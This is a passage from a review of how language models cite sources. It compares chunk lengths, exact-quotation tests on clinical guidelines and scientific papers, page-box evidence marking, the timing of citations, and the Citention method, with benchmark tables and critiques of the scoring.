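| 8–15 | 0.375, 0.625 (4) | 0.372, 0.667 (8) | 0.451, 0.686 (8) | 0.497, 0.756 (8) |
| 16–31 | 0.536, 0.548 (8) | 0.398, 0.677 (4) | 0.551, 0.738 (16) | 0.393, 0.773 (8) |
| 32–63 | 0.448, 0.636 (16) | 0.495, 0.688 (32) | 0.612, 0.849 (8) | 0.718, 0.751 (16) |

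A longer chunk gave a higher F1 than the shortest one in all 16 cells, with a median gain of 40%. The best length was four or eight sentences in 12 of them. The researchers describe this as a peak at intermediate lengths, but in nine cells the best length was also the longest that the group allows. F1 rises and then falls only in the other seven.

The best chunk length also depended on the task. In the 16–31 group, four-sentence chunks were best for all four models on multi-hop questions, where the evidence is separate facts far apart in the document. For government report summaries, which condense long continuous stretches of text, 16-sentence chunks were best for three of the four models.

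Chunk length had little effect on the answers themselves. Moving from single sentences to the chunk length that produced the best citations changed the models' answer scores by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

### A scoring rule that favours longer chunks

The precision rule counts a chunk as correct if any part of it is relevant, so longer chunks are more likely to count as correct. In the 16–31 group, GPT-OSS-120B's precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. If each of the eight two-sentence chunks in a 16-sentence chunk had an independent 31% chance of being relevant, the long chunk would have a 95% chance of counting as correct. Relevant sentences tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but the rule alone could produce much of the rise.

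The researchers reply that recall doesn't have this bias, because the judge reads all the cited text together, however it is divided into chunks. Recall peaked below the longest available chunk length in 15 of the 16 cells, which is good evidence that very long chunks do harm but weaker evidence about very short ones. In seven cells, recall was highest with the shortest chunks, so the whole gain in F1 there must have come from precision.

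The large gains for the bigger models in the 16–31 group are more reliable. Recall peaked at four-sentence chunks for Llama-70B and at eight-sentence chunks for GPT-OSS-120B, so both found better support when they could cite more than two sentences at a time.

The researchers also point out that models could get high precision by citing only the single most relevant sentence, but they don't. In the 8–15 group, when models cited single sentences, they cited about nine per statement, and only 30–39% of those were relevant. The researchers conclude that models naturally work with spans longer than a sentence. Another explanation could be ordinary over-citing, which other models also do with whole passages. In either case, the reader has to look up about nine scattered sentences per statement, most of them irrelevant.

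Whether people find longer chunks easier to check is still unknown. The researchers didn't measure this, but they give their impressions from labelling 200 statements by hand. With chunks of one or two sentences, they often had to read beyond the citation to judge the claim. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

### Picking the best length in advance

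The table's best lengths were chosen after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the gains because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. To check this, the researchers chose the best length for each task using half of the questions and applied it to the other half.

| Model | F1, single sentences | F1, length chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.472 | 0.579 |
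| Llama-70B | 0.520 | 0.675 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.596 | 0.734 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.631 | 0.732 |

The gains survived. On average they were 73% as large as those from picking the best length for each task with hindsight.

This check also avoids a problem caused by grouping statements by how many sentences the model cited, since the same group can contain different kinds of statements at different chunk lengths. To cite 16 sentences in two-sentence chunks, a model has to list at least eight chunks. Llama-70B cited 16–31 sentences for only 225 statements with two-sentence chunks, compared with 1,141 with eight-sentence chunks. The 225 may be unusually hard statements, or ones where the model cited almost at random. The researchers reasonably answer that they are measuring the quality of citations, not their frequency, but that doesn't make the two sets of statements comparable.

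The check has the opposite weakness. It includes all statements, so it no longer holds the amount of cited text constant. Longer chunks do better in both analyses, so the general result is fairly convincing, but neither analysis gives a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

### Do short chunks hurt larger models more?

The researchers conclude that short chunks hurt larger models most when a statement cites a small or moderate amount of text. Their clearest evidence comes from the 16–31 group, where using the best chunk length improved F1 by 2.2% for Llama-8B and 70.2% for Llama-70B. The gains were 34.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 96.7% for GPT-OSS-120B.

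In this group, chunk length changes which models score higher. With two-sentence chunks, Llama-8B scored 0.536, ahead of Llama-70B (0.398) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.393). With four-sentence chunks, it scored 0.547, behind Llama-70B (0.677) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.694). A benchmark that used only two-sentence chunks would have ranked the smallest of the four models second and the largest last.

The chatbot questions account for much of Llama-8B's apparent insensitivity to chunk length. On these questions, its F1 fell from 0.545 with two-sentence chunks to 0.194 with four, while Llama-70B's rose from 0.129 to 0.485. Such large changes suggest that few statements were involved. Without the chatbot questions, the average gains across the other three tasks are about 25% for Llama-8B, 52% for Llama-70B and 68% for GPT-OSS-120B. The larger models still gain more, but the differences are much smaller. Llama-8B's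 lead over Llama-70B with two-sentence chunks also shrinks, from 0.14 to 0.05.

The other groups don't show a consistent effect of model size. GPT-OSS-120B gained the most of the four models in the 4–7 group and the least in the 32–63 group, where its F1 improved by 4.7%.

When all statements count, the larger model in each family does better even when citing single sentences, as the table of lengths chosen in advance shows, so short citations don't generally favour small models. With better chunk lengths, Llama-70B's lead over Llama-8B doubles from about 0.05 to 0.10, while GPT-OSS-120B's small lead over GPT-OSS-20B disappears. Changing the unit of citation therefore shifts the effect of model size in opposite directions in the two families.

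### Quoting clinical guidelines

An exact quotation lets the reader check a claim without opening the document. *Verifiable by Construction* required one for every claim in its clinical test, in which 14 models answered 222 questions from four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines: one factual, one about a specific patient, and one about how to discuss the topic with a patient.

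DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the relevant sections once, and every model received the same ones, so differences in search can't explain differences between the models. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each claim.

The researchers then put every claim through four checks:

1. Does a citation follow the claim? A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
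2. Does the quotation appear in the section that the model named? A program checks this, and ignores small differences in formatting and omissions marked with an ellipsis.
3. Do the quotations support at least part of the claim?
4. Do they support every point in it?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the last two judgements using only the question, the claim and the quotations, which is roughly what a clinician would see when reading the answer without opening the guideline.

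All figures below are percentages of each model's claims. The last two columns show results from two further experiments: a search for missing evidence and a stricter prompt.

| Model | Cited | Exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | After search for missing evidence | Fully supported, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |
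| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
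| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash, more than 40% of claims failed one of the first two checks. The other 11 models gave an exact quotation for over 90% of their claims, but many of those quotations left something out. Claude Opus 5 copied all 1,065 of its quotations accurately, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

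Some of the early losses come from formatting. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer, where they counted only for the last claim. When the researchers let a citation count for up to five claims before it, the share of the model's claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. But many of the quotations were inaccurate, so only 63.2% of claims had an exact quotation.

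### What the quotations leave out

Claude Opus 5 claimed that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quotation covered the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start, so a clinician would still have to open the guideline to check the timing.

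Of the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5's exact quotations did not fully support, 347 contained additions of this kind. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did. The rest applied advice to too broad a group of patients or presented an association as a cause.

Long sentences are harder to support because they contain more details, and Claude Opus 5 writes many of them. About half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But it also did worse on claims of similar length:

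| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5, fully supported (%) | GPT-5.4, fully supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3 | 81.0 |
| 25–34 words | 42.6 | 76.4 |
| 35 words or more | 28.1 | 72.1 |

These percentages cover only claims with an exact quotation, so the overall figures are slightly higher than before: 37.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.4. If Claude Opus 5's sentences had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, its figure would have been about 44.5%. Sentence length therefore explains about seven of the 39 percentage points between them.

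The amount of quoted text doesn't explain the rest either. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both quoted about 1.2 characters for each character in a claim, yet Gemini's quotations fully supported 73.5% of its quoted claims, nearly twice Claude's share. Claude seems to quote the text that supports a claim's main point and leave out the text that supports its details.

### Evidence that the models had read but not quoted

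The missing details could have come from the model's memory or from parts of the guidelines that it read but didn't quote. To find out which, the researchers took each partly supported claim that contained an unsupported addition and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the supplied sections for text supporting that addition. A program then checked that the text DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned appeared in those sections.

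The search filled 316 of 345 such gaps for Claude Opus 5, raising its share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4 rose from 75.6% to 92.7%, so the difference between the two models fell from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. Most of Claude's unsupported details were therefore in the text it was given. The three weakest models stayed below 45% because the search covered only claims that already had an exact quotation partially supporting them.

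The program could confirm only that the extra text was genuine. DeepSeek judged whether that text filled the gap, so the recovered figures may be somewhat too high.

The prompt's instruction to quote a "SHORT" passage partly caused the incomplete quotations. The researchers reran the test with an instruction to quote text that supports every point in the claim. Quotations became 27% longer on average, and the share of quoted claims with full support rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 each gave fully supporting quotations for about 88% of all their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 54.0%, still far below the 85.1% that the supplied text could apparently support.

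GPT-4.1-mini did worse overall with the stricter prompt. When it supplied a quotation, the claim was more often fully supported, but the share of its claims with an exact quotation fell from 36.3% to 21.1%. Telling a model to quote more completely seems to help little if it can't copy text reliably.

Some of the change for the other models could be due to chance. The researchers ran the original test three times, and Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. With the stricter prompt, it scored 16.9 points higher than in the first run, but only 12.8 points higher than the average of the three.

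### The judge that also took the test

DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the sections, decided which sentences were claims, judged the support and searched for missing evidence, and it was also one of the 14 models being tested. It could have favoured its own answers or those of the larger model in its family.

Two other judges give no sign of this. The percentages below again cover only claims with an exact quotation.

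| Model tested | Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Judge: GPT-5-mini | Judge: Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.8 | 72.6 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.0 | 77.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 29.6 |

Grok judged every model more strictly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell by about as much as those of the two GPT models. GPT-5-mini gave its own answers a slightly lower score than DeepSeek gave them. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. But Grok and GPT-5-mini repeated only the verdicts on support, so their scores can't rule out bias in earlier steps, such as deciding what counts as a claim.

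Two of the researchers also labelled 70 cases by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but one upgraded four of its 30 "partly supported" verdicts and the other upgraded five, so the judge may be a little too strict. If it was equally strict with Claude Opus 5 throughout, the model's true score would be about 45–47% rather than 37.1%, which is still far below GPT-5.4's.

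### Accurate quotations and sufficient quotations

Larger models, judging by their product names, tend to quote more accurately. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the check, compared with 98.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% for Claude Opus 5. The figures were 78.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 97.6% for GLM-5.2. But the smaller models in these comparisons are also older, and GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 66.2%, was the only model that didn't reason before answering. Newer small models do much better. GPT-5-mini scored 99.1%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 97.4%.

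Size is a poor guide to whether a model quotes enough. Claude Opus 5 barely beat Claude Sonnet 5 with the original prompt, and with either prompt GPT-5-mini fully supported slightly more of its claims than GPT-5.4 did. Size does seem to help within a single release, though. Averaged over three runs, quotations fully supported 78.4% of GPT-5.4's claims and 65.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's, and 75.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and 60.5% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. These 13- to 15-point gaps are much smaller than the 37-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, so the developers' training choices probably matter more than size.

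### Quoting scientific papers

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions, each about one scientific paper. The models had to support their claims with quotations from the paper. A program checked the quotations against the paper and against a list of acceptable evidence. Precision is the share of quotations that match something on the list. Answering a question requires certain sections of the paper, and coverage is the share of those sections from which the model quoted at least one acceptable passage.

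| Model | Quotations found in the paper | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.817 | 0.723 | 0.955 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.835 | 0.491 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.647 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.786 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.809 | 0.569 | 0.876 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.716 | 0.843 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.840 | 0.744 | 0.776 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.636 |

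The program found at most 84.5% of any model's quotations, far below the near-perfect scores in the clinical test. It corrects for many of the errors that come from extracting text from PDF files, such as stray spaces and broken words, but it probably still rejects some accurate quotations. The clinical guidelines were already plain text, so they needed no extraction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score here and one of the lowest in the clinical test, so a low accuracy score may reflect the format of a test as much as the model's ability to copy.

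The models again differed in how much they cited. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash covered most of the needed sections but added many quotations that weren't on the list. GPT-4.1 was more selective and missed more sections. Imran and Solanky say Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest precision, but in their results Gemini 3 Flash's was lower.

All eight models scored at least 4.7 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they differed much less in accuracy than in citation quality. Coverage varied most on multi-hop questions, from 0.542 to 0.958. These questions were also the hardest for GPT-5.2 in CiteControl.

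Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall, but it had also written the questions, chosen the acceptable evidence and graded the answers. The program that checked the quotations applied the same test to every model, but the list of acceptable evidence might favour a model that tends to pick the same passages as Gemini. With only 100 questions, small differences between the models mean little.

GPT models don't always cite better than Claude models. On another set of scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a citation faithfulness score of 0.528 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.417 for GPT-5.5, both in their "Thinking" modes. The clinical ranking may therefore reflect how each model responds to a request for short quotations more than its general ability to attribute.

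### Marking the evidence on a page

A citation can also point to an exact place on a page. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models images of PDF pages and 1,897 questions about them. The PDFs averaged 41 pages, and some questions came with several PDFs. The models had to answer each question and draw a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer.

The main score is the percentage of questions with both a good answer and good evidence. Evidence counts as good if the boxes cover at least 60% of the essential items, or if a judge model rates them as supporting the answer well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.0, Gemini 3 Flash 65.4 and GPT-5.4 59.0. GPT-5.4 had the best answers of all 20 models, averaging the equivalent of 87.1 out of 100. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, had a main score of only 22.5, although its answers averaged 72.3.

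Boxes in roughly the right place but with the wrong edges accounted for only 1–5% of the failures, while boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong item accounted for 35–52%. In most of the remaining failures, the answer itself was wrong.

Two families of open Qwen models show how size affects attribution. Some of these models, like the GPT-OSS models, use only part of their parameters for each word.

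| Model | Total parameters | Used per word | Answer rating | Good answer and evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8B | 8B | 61.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30B | 3B | 62.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32B | 32B | 72.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235B | 22B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 9B | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35B | 3B | 76.4 | 10.7 |
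| Qwen3.5-122B | 122B | 10B | 73.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 17B | 76.5 | 18.3 |

Larger models generally did better, but the number of parameters used per word seems to matter more than the total. Qwen3-VL-32B, which uses all its parameters for each word, scored twice as high as the 30B model, which uses 3 billion per word. In the newer family, the 27B model almost matched the 397B one. The 35B model's answers were as good as the 397B model's, but it gave a good answer with good evidence less often (10.7% against 18.3%).

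In this test, models must read page images and give coordinates as well as choose the right passage. Ma and colleagues adjusted the image resolution to how much input each model could take, so some models may have seen less detail than others. They also used Gemini 3 Flash to help choose the evidence and write the questions, which could have favoured the Gemini models. The main judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also the top-scoring open model. Comparisons within the Qwen3.5 family are more reliable because no model in that family was used to build or judge the test.

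## Does it help to choose the evidence first or to add citations afterwards?

Citing while writing works best for models that can do it reliably, and adding citations afterwards works better for the rest. Small models are more likely to be unreliable at citing while they write, but training matters at least as much as size.

Adding citations afterwards is less studied. Schreieder and colleagues found that, of the methods that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before the model writes its answer and 18% look for evidence only afterwards.

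### Answers from memory

In one of ALCE's experiments, GPT-3.5 answered the questions without seeing any passages. For each statement, a search program then picked the most similar of the top 100 passages and attached it as the only citation. The citation scores below list recall first, then precision. Correctness is the share of the expected content that the answers contained.

| Question set | Citations, while writing | Citations, afterwards | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, from memory |
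|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 73.6 / 72.5 | 26.7 / 26.7 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| QAMPARI | 20.5 / 20.9 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 20.8 | 32.9 |
| ELI5 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 15.5 / 15.5 | 12.0 | 18.6 |

The answers from memory were more correct on two of the three sets, but their citations were far worse. Gao and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model. Without passages, it often wrote true sentences that didn't resemble any passage, so the search program couldn't find a suitable match.

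This experiment changes both when the citations are added and whether the model reads the documents before answering. It shows that adding citations to an answer written from memory works badly, but it gives little evidence about adding them to an answer based on the documents.

ALCE also tested a form of choosing the evidence first, in which GPT-3.5 extracted useful snippets from ten passages, discarded passages it judged irrelevant, and answered from the snippets. On ASQA, correctness rose by one point, but citation recall fell to 65.3 and precision to 57.4. When the model instead searched for passages as it wrote, recall was lower still, at 58.3, and precision was 58.2. Gao and colleagues found that the model struggled to write detailed search queries before it had seen any passages.

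### Picking the best of several drafts

The most effective method in ALCE was to generate four drafts with GPT-3.5 and keep the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall. This raised citation recall from 73.6 to 84.8 on ASQA and from 51.1 to 69.3 on ELI5.

As with the ASQA sample described earlier, these scores are too high because the same entailment model selects the best draft and then scores it. A draft can be selected because its citations are better, or because the entailment model wrongly accepted more of its sentences. Suppose each of four drafts contains one unsupported sentence, and the entailment model wrongly accepts 10% of such sentences. A single draft passes 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of the four passes $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$ of the time, so the score more than triples without any improvement in the citations.

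In that sample, human raters confirmed only about half of the gain. On ELI5 they confirmed almost all of it. Citation recall rose from 50.8 to 59.7 by their ratings and from 52.8 to 63.0 by ALCE's. Picking drafts therefore improves citations, but it requires the model to write four answers instead of one. It didn't make the answers more correct, as correctness went from 40.4 to 40.2 on ASQA and from 12.0 to 11.4 on ELI5.

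### Three methods on long documents

*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) made a fairer comparison by giving models the document both when they cited while writing and when they added citations afterwards. The six tasks were answering questions about scientific papers (QASPER), answering questions about Wikipedia pages, classifying findings in scientific articles, checking claims, interpreting contracts, and summarizing government reports. The average document length ranged from 1,300 to 8,500 words across tasks.

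Both methods used a search program to pick two paragraphs, or five sentences for the claim-checking task. The program looked for text that matched the finished answer when adding citations afterwards. When choosing the evidence first, it looked for text that matched the question, and the model saw only that text. The researchers also repeated the experiments with each document cut to its ten most relevant segments.

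The scores below are averages over the six tasks, out of 100.

| Model | Evidence first | Citing while writing | Citing while writing, shortened document | Citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.0 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B, trained for the tasks) | 54.8 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 26.3 | 32.0 | 46.2 |
| Longchat 7B | 36.3 | 10.5 | 17.2 | 40.5 |

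Citing while writing worked best for the two OpenAI models and Flan-T5-XL, and worst for the two 7B models, which had only a prompt with examples. When Mistral summarized government reports, its citations supported none of its sentences. But Flan-T5-XL is smaller than either 7B model and had the highest score in the table, so the best method depended on whether a model could cite, not on its size alone.

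The averages also combine two scoring methods. On three tasks, Buchmann and colleagues compared the citations with a fixed list, which penalizes extra citations. On the other three, an automatic judge checked only whether the cited text supported the answer. The search program always returned the same number of passages, which was often too many. When a question needs one paragraph and the program returns two, F1 can't exceed 0.67.

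On the three tasks scored by a judge, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL scored higher on average when citing afterwards than when citing while writing (60.0 against 50.7 for GPT-3.5, and 72.7 against 67.7 for Flan-T5-XL). Only GPT-4 still scored higher when citing while writing (62.3 against 57.7). Citing while writing therefore does better overall for GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL only because of the tasks with fixed lists.

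The extra paragraphs don't explain all of that advantage. On the scientific classification task, citing afterwards scored 22 to 24 for those three models, far below the limit. The answers there are single words, which give a search program little to match. Summaries give it more to match, because their sentences repeat much of the report's wording. On summaries, citing afterwards was at least as good for all five models, and for Flan-T5-XL it scored 90 against 71.

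Choosing the evidence first had the lowest average for the three stronger models, but it did well on QASPER. GPT-4's citations supported 83% of its answers there, compared with 76% when it cited while writing. A model given only two paragraphs has little else to base its answer on. However, the answers got worse, with GPT-4's score falling from 68 to 56, presumably because the search sometimes missed the evidence it needed. When models choose the evidence instead, they tend to pick too much.

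Buchmann and colleagues ran each experiment once and tested GPT-4 on only 100 examples per task. Their 7B models are from 2023. The newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B cite single passages almost perfectly, so a model of this size no longer needs a search program for simple questions.

### Coverage and correctness

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses such as medicine and law. They compared the two approaches on ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long texts), REASONS (scientific citations) and FEVER (fact-checking). Nearly all their methods used Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can't show whether the best approach depends on model size.

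The two main scores are *correctness*, which is citation F1, and *coverage*, which is the share of the correct citations that appear in the response. Each cell below gives correctness, then coverage. The basic methods search for evidence once. The advanced method for citing while writing adds step-by-step reasoning, and the advanced method for citing afterwards searches repeatedly and checks each citation.

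| Dataset | Basic, while writing | Basic, afterwards | Advanced, while writing | Advanced, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.34, 0.62 | 0.21, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.75 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.17, 0.58 | 0.09, 0.78 | 0.12, 0.65 | 0.12, 0.78 |
| REASONS | 0.28, 0.80 | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.27, 0.97 | 0.26, 0.99 |
| FEVER | 0.77, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.94, 0.27 | 0.77, 0.74 |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage than citing while writing in all eight comparisons. It had lower correctness in six, though in three of those the difference was about a point. The trade-off was largest on FEVER, where the advanced method for citing while writing had much higher correctness but little more than a third of the coverage.

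It isn't clear what coverage measures. As defined, it should be almost the same as recall, but on FEVER the advanced method for citing while writing had a recall of 0.88 and a coverage of 0.27. It is labelled "entailed coverage" in one of the paper's figures, so it may depend on whether the cited text supports the answer.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that searching for evidence matters most. On ALCE, the highest correctness by far, 0.88, came from a method that was meant to add citations afterwards and used a prompt without any search. But the model was told to give the answer and the citations in the same reply, so it is doubtful that the citations were added afterwards.

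Human raters also found all claims properly supported more often when the model added citations afterwards (78% of responses) than when it cited while writing (69%). But these averages cover every method in each group, including the prompt-only ones, so they don't isolate the effect of timing. This evidence isn't strong enough to support the recommendation for medicine and law.

### Using a language model for the second step

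A language model can also add citations after the answer is written. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, gave models a question, a finished answer and a text, and asked which sentences in the text supported the answer. This tests how model size affects the citation step alone. The scores are F1, out of 100.

| Model | SQuAD (simple questions) | HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) |
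|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 46.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 8B | 82.6 | 51.0 |
| Llama 70B | 95.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama 1B, trained for the task | 96.1 | 78.2 |

Without training, larger models did better, but the 70B model was barely ahead of the 8B model on multi-hop questions. On those questions, the 70B model's precision was 87.6 and its recall only 37.5. Models also leave out evidence when they cite while writing, so a separate citation step doesn't prevent these omissions.

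Training made a bigger difference than size. The usual way to create training data is to have a large model mark the evidence for existing answers, but the model's mistakes then become part of the data. Radevski and colleagues instead chose the evidence first, taking sentences from Wikipedia, often from linked articles. They then had Llama 70B write a question and answer that those sentences supported, so the correct evidence was known from the start. Finally, they added similar but unrelated articles to make the evidence harder to find.

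A 1B model trained on about a million of these examples beat the untrained 70B model on both sets in the table. Models trained on evidence that other models had marked scored only 54 to 56 on HotpotQA. The new training questions resemble HotpotQA's, which probably explains some of the lead. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions drawn from stories, exams and news, the 70B model scored higher, 79.8 to 74.8.

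Radevski and colleagues also asked 12 people to check answers with or without the supporting sentences highlighted. With the trained model's highlights, they took 149 seconds per answer and judged 86% correctly, compared with 172 seconds and 84% without highlights. Accuracy fell to 77% with the untrained 1B model's highlights, which suggests that bad citations can be worse than none. With so few people, though, the differences could be due to chance.

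### Adding up several scores

Buchmann and Gurevych's Citention combines the approaches. It keeps the model's answer but chooses the citations again, using three kinds of score for each passage.

1. **The model's own citation.** If the model cited passage 4, the score is the probability it gave to writing "[4]". When the citation consists of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the score is their geometric mean, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$. A passage the model didn't cite gets 0.
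2. **Attention.** As a model writes each word, components called attention heads give a weight to every earlier word in its input and answer. For each head, Citention adds up the weights that an answer word gives to the words of a passage, and averages this sum over the answer. It then combines the heads in three ways: counting all of them equally, using only those that best pick out relevant passages, or learning a separate weight for each.
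3. **Search.** Two programs score how well the passage matches the question and answer. One (BM25) compares words, and the other (Dragon) compares meanings.

This gives six scores per passage. Citention multiplies each score by a weight learned from training questions, adds the results and cites the $k$ passages with the highest totals.

Take the question about the coup in Kinshasa again. Here are some invented scores, with one score of each kind and equal weights:

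| Passage | Own citation | Attention | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the capital) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 (irrelevant) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 (the coup) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The model had cited passages 3 and 4. Passage 2 shares words with the question, so the search score lifts it above passage 3. With $k = 2$, Citention cites the correct pair.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested this on CiteControl, their benchmark with known evidence, and on two other tasks, QASPER and government report summaries. The first four columns below show average filtered recall on CiteControl. The last two show the average percentage of statements that the citations supported on the other tasks. "Attention" is the version that uses only the best heads.

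| Model | Own citations | Attention | Dragon | All combined | Further tasks, own citations | Further tasks, all combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 74.4 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 7.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.7 | 52.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 44.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1 | 69.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 39.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 | 66.6 | 85.9 | 92.8 | 53.1 | 67.0 |
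| Qwen3-32B | 89.3 | 74.5 | 85.5 | 93.8 | 55.9 | 60.5 |

On CiteControl, Dragon beat the model's own citations for all three Llama models and Qwen3-1.7B, but not for Qwen3-8B or 32B. The combination had the best average over all six datasets for every model. On CiteControl, though, leaving out attention worked slightly better for Qwen3-1.7B and 8B, and on the further tasks, attention alone was about a point better than the combination for all six models.

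Citention also reduces the effect of model size. On MuSiQue, it cut the gap between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-1.7B from 35 points to 10 (85.4 against 75.2). Within the Qwen family, the smallest model gained the most. But Llama-3.3-70B gained about as much on CiteControl as Llama-3.1-8B, because without Citention its citations were no better than the smaller model's.

Some of this gain may come from citing more passages, because Citention, like Dragon, always gives the full $k$ citations that CiteControl allows. In the example, $k$ would be 3, so Citention would also cite the irrelevant passage, without lowering its score. A measure of precision would show whether the extra recall comes with more irrelevant citations, but Buchmann and Gurevych don't report one for Citention.

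Attention scores are unavailable for closed models. Common ways of running open models quickly don't expose them either, so Citention needs an extra pass over the text. The scores also became less accurate when they included the model's written reasoning, so the researchers masked it. Attention can fail when the answer is just "yes" or "no". On such questions, Qwen3-32B scored only 15 when all attention heads were weighted equally, although the citations it wrote itself were almost perfect.

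### Repairing quotations

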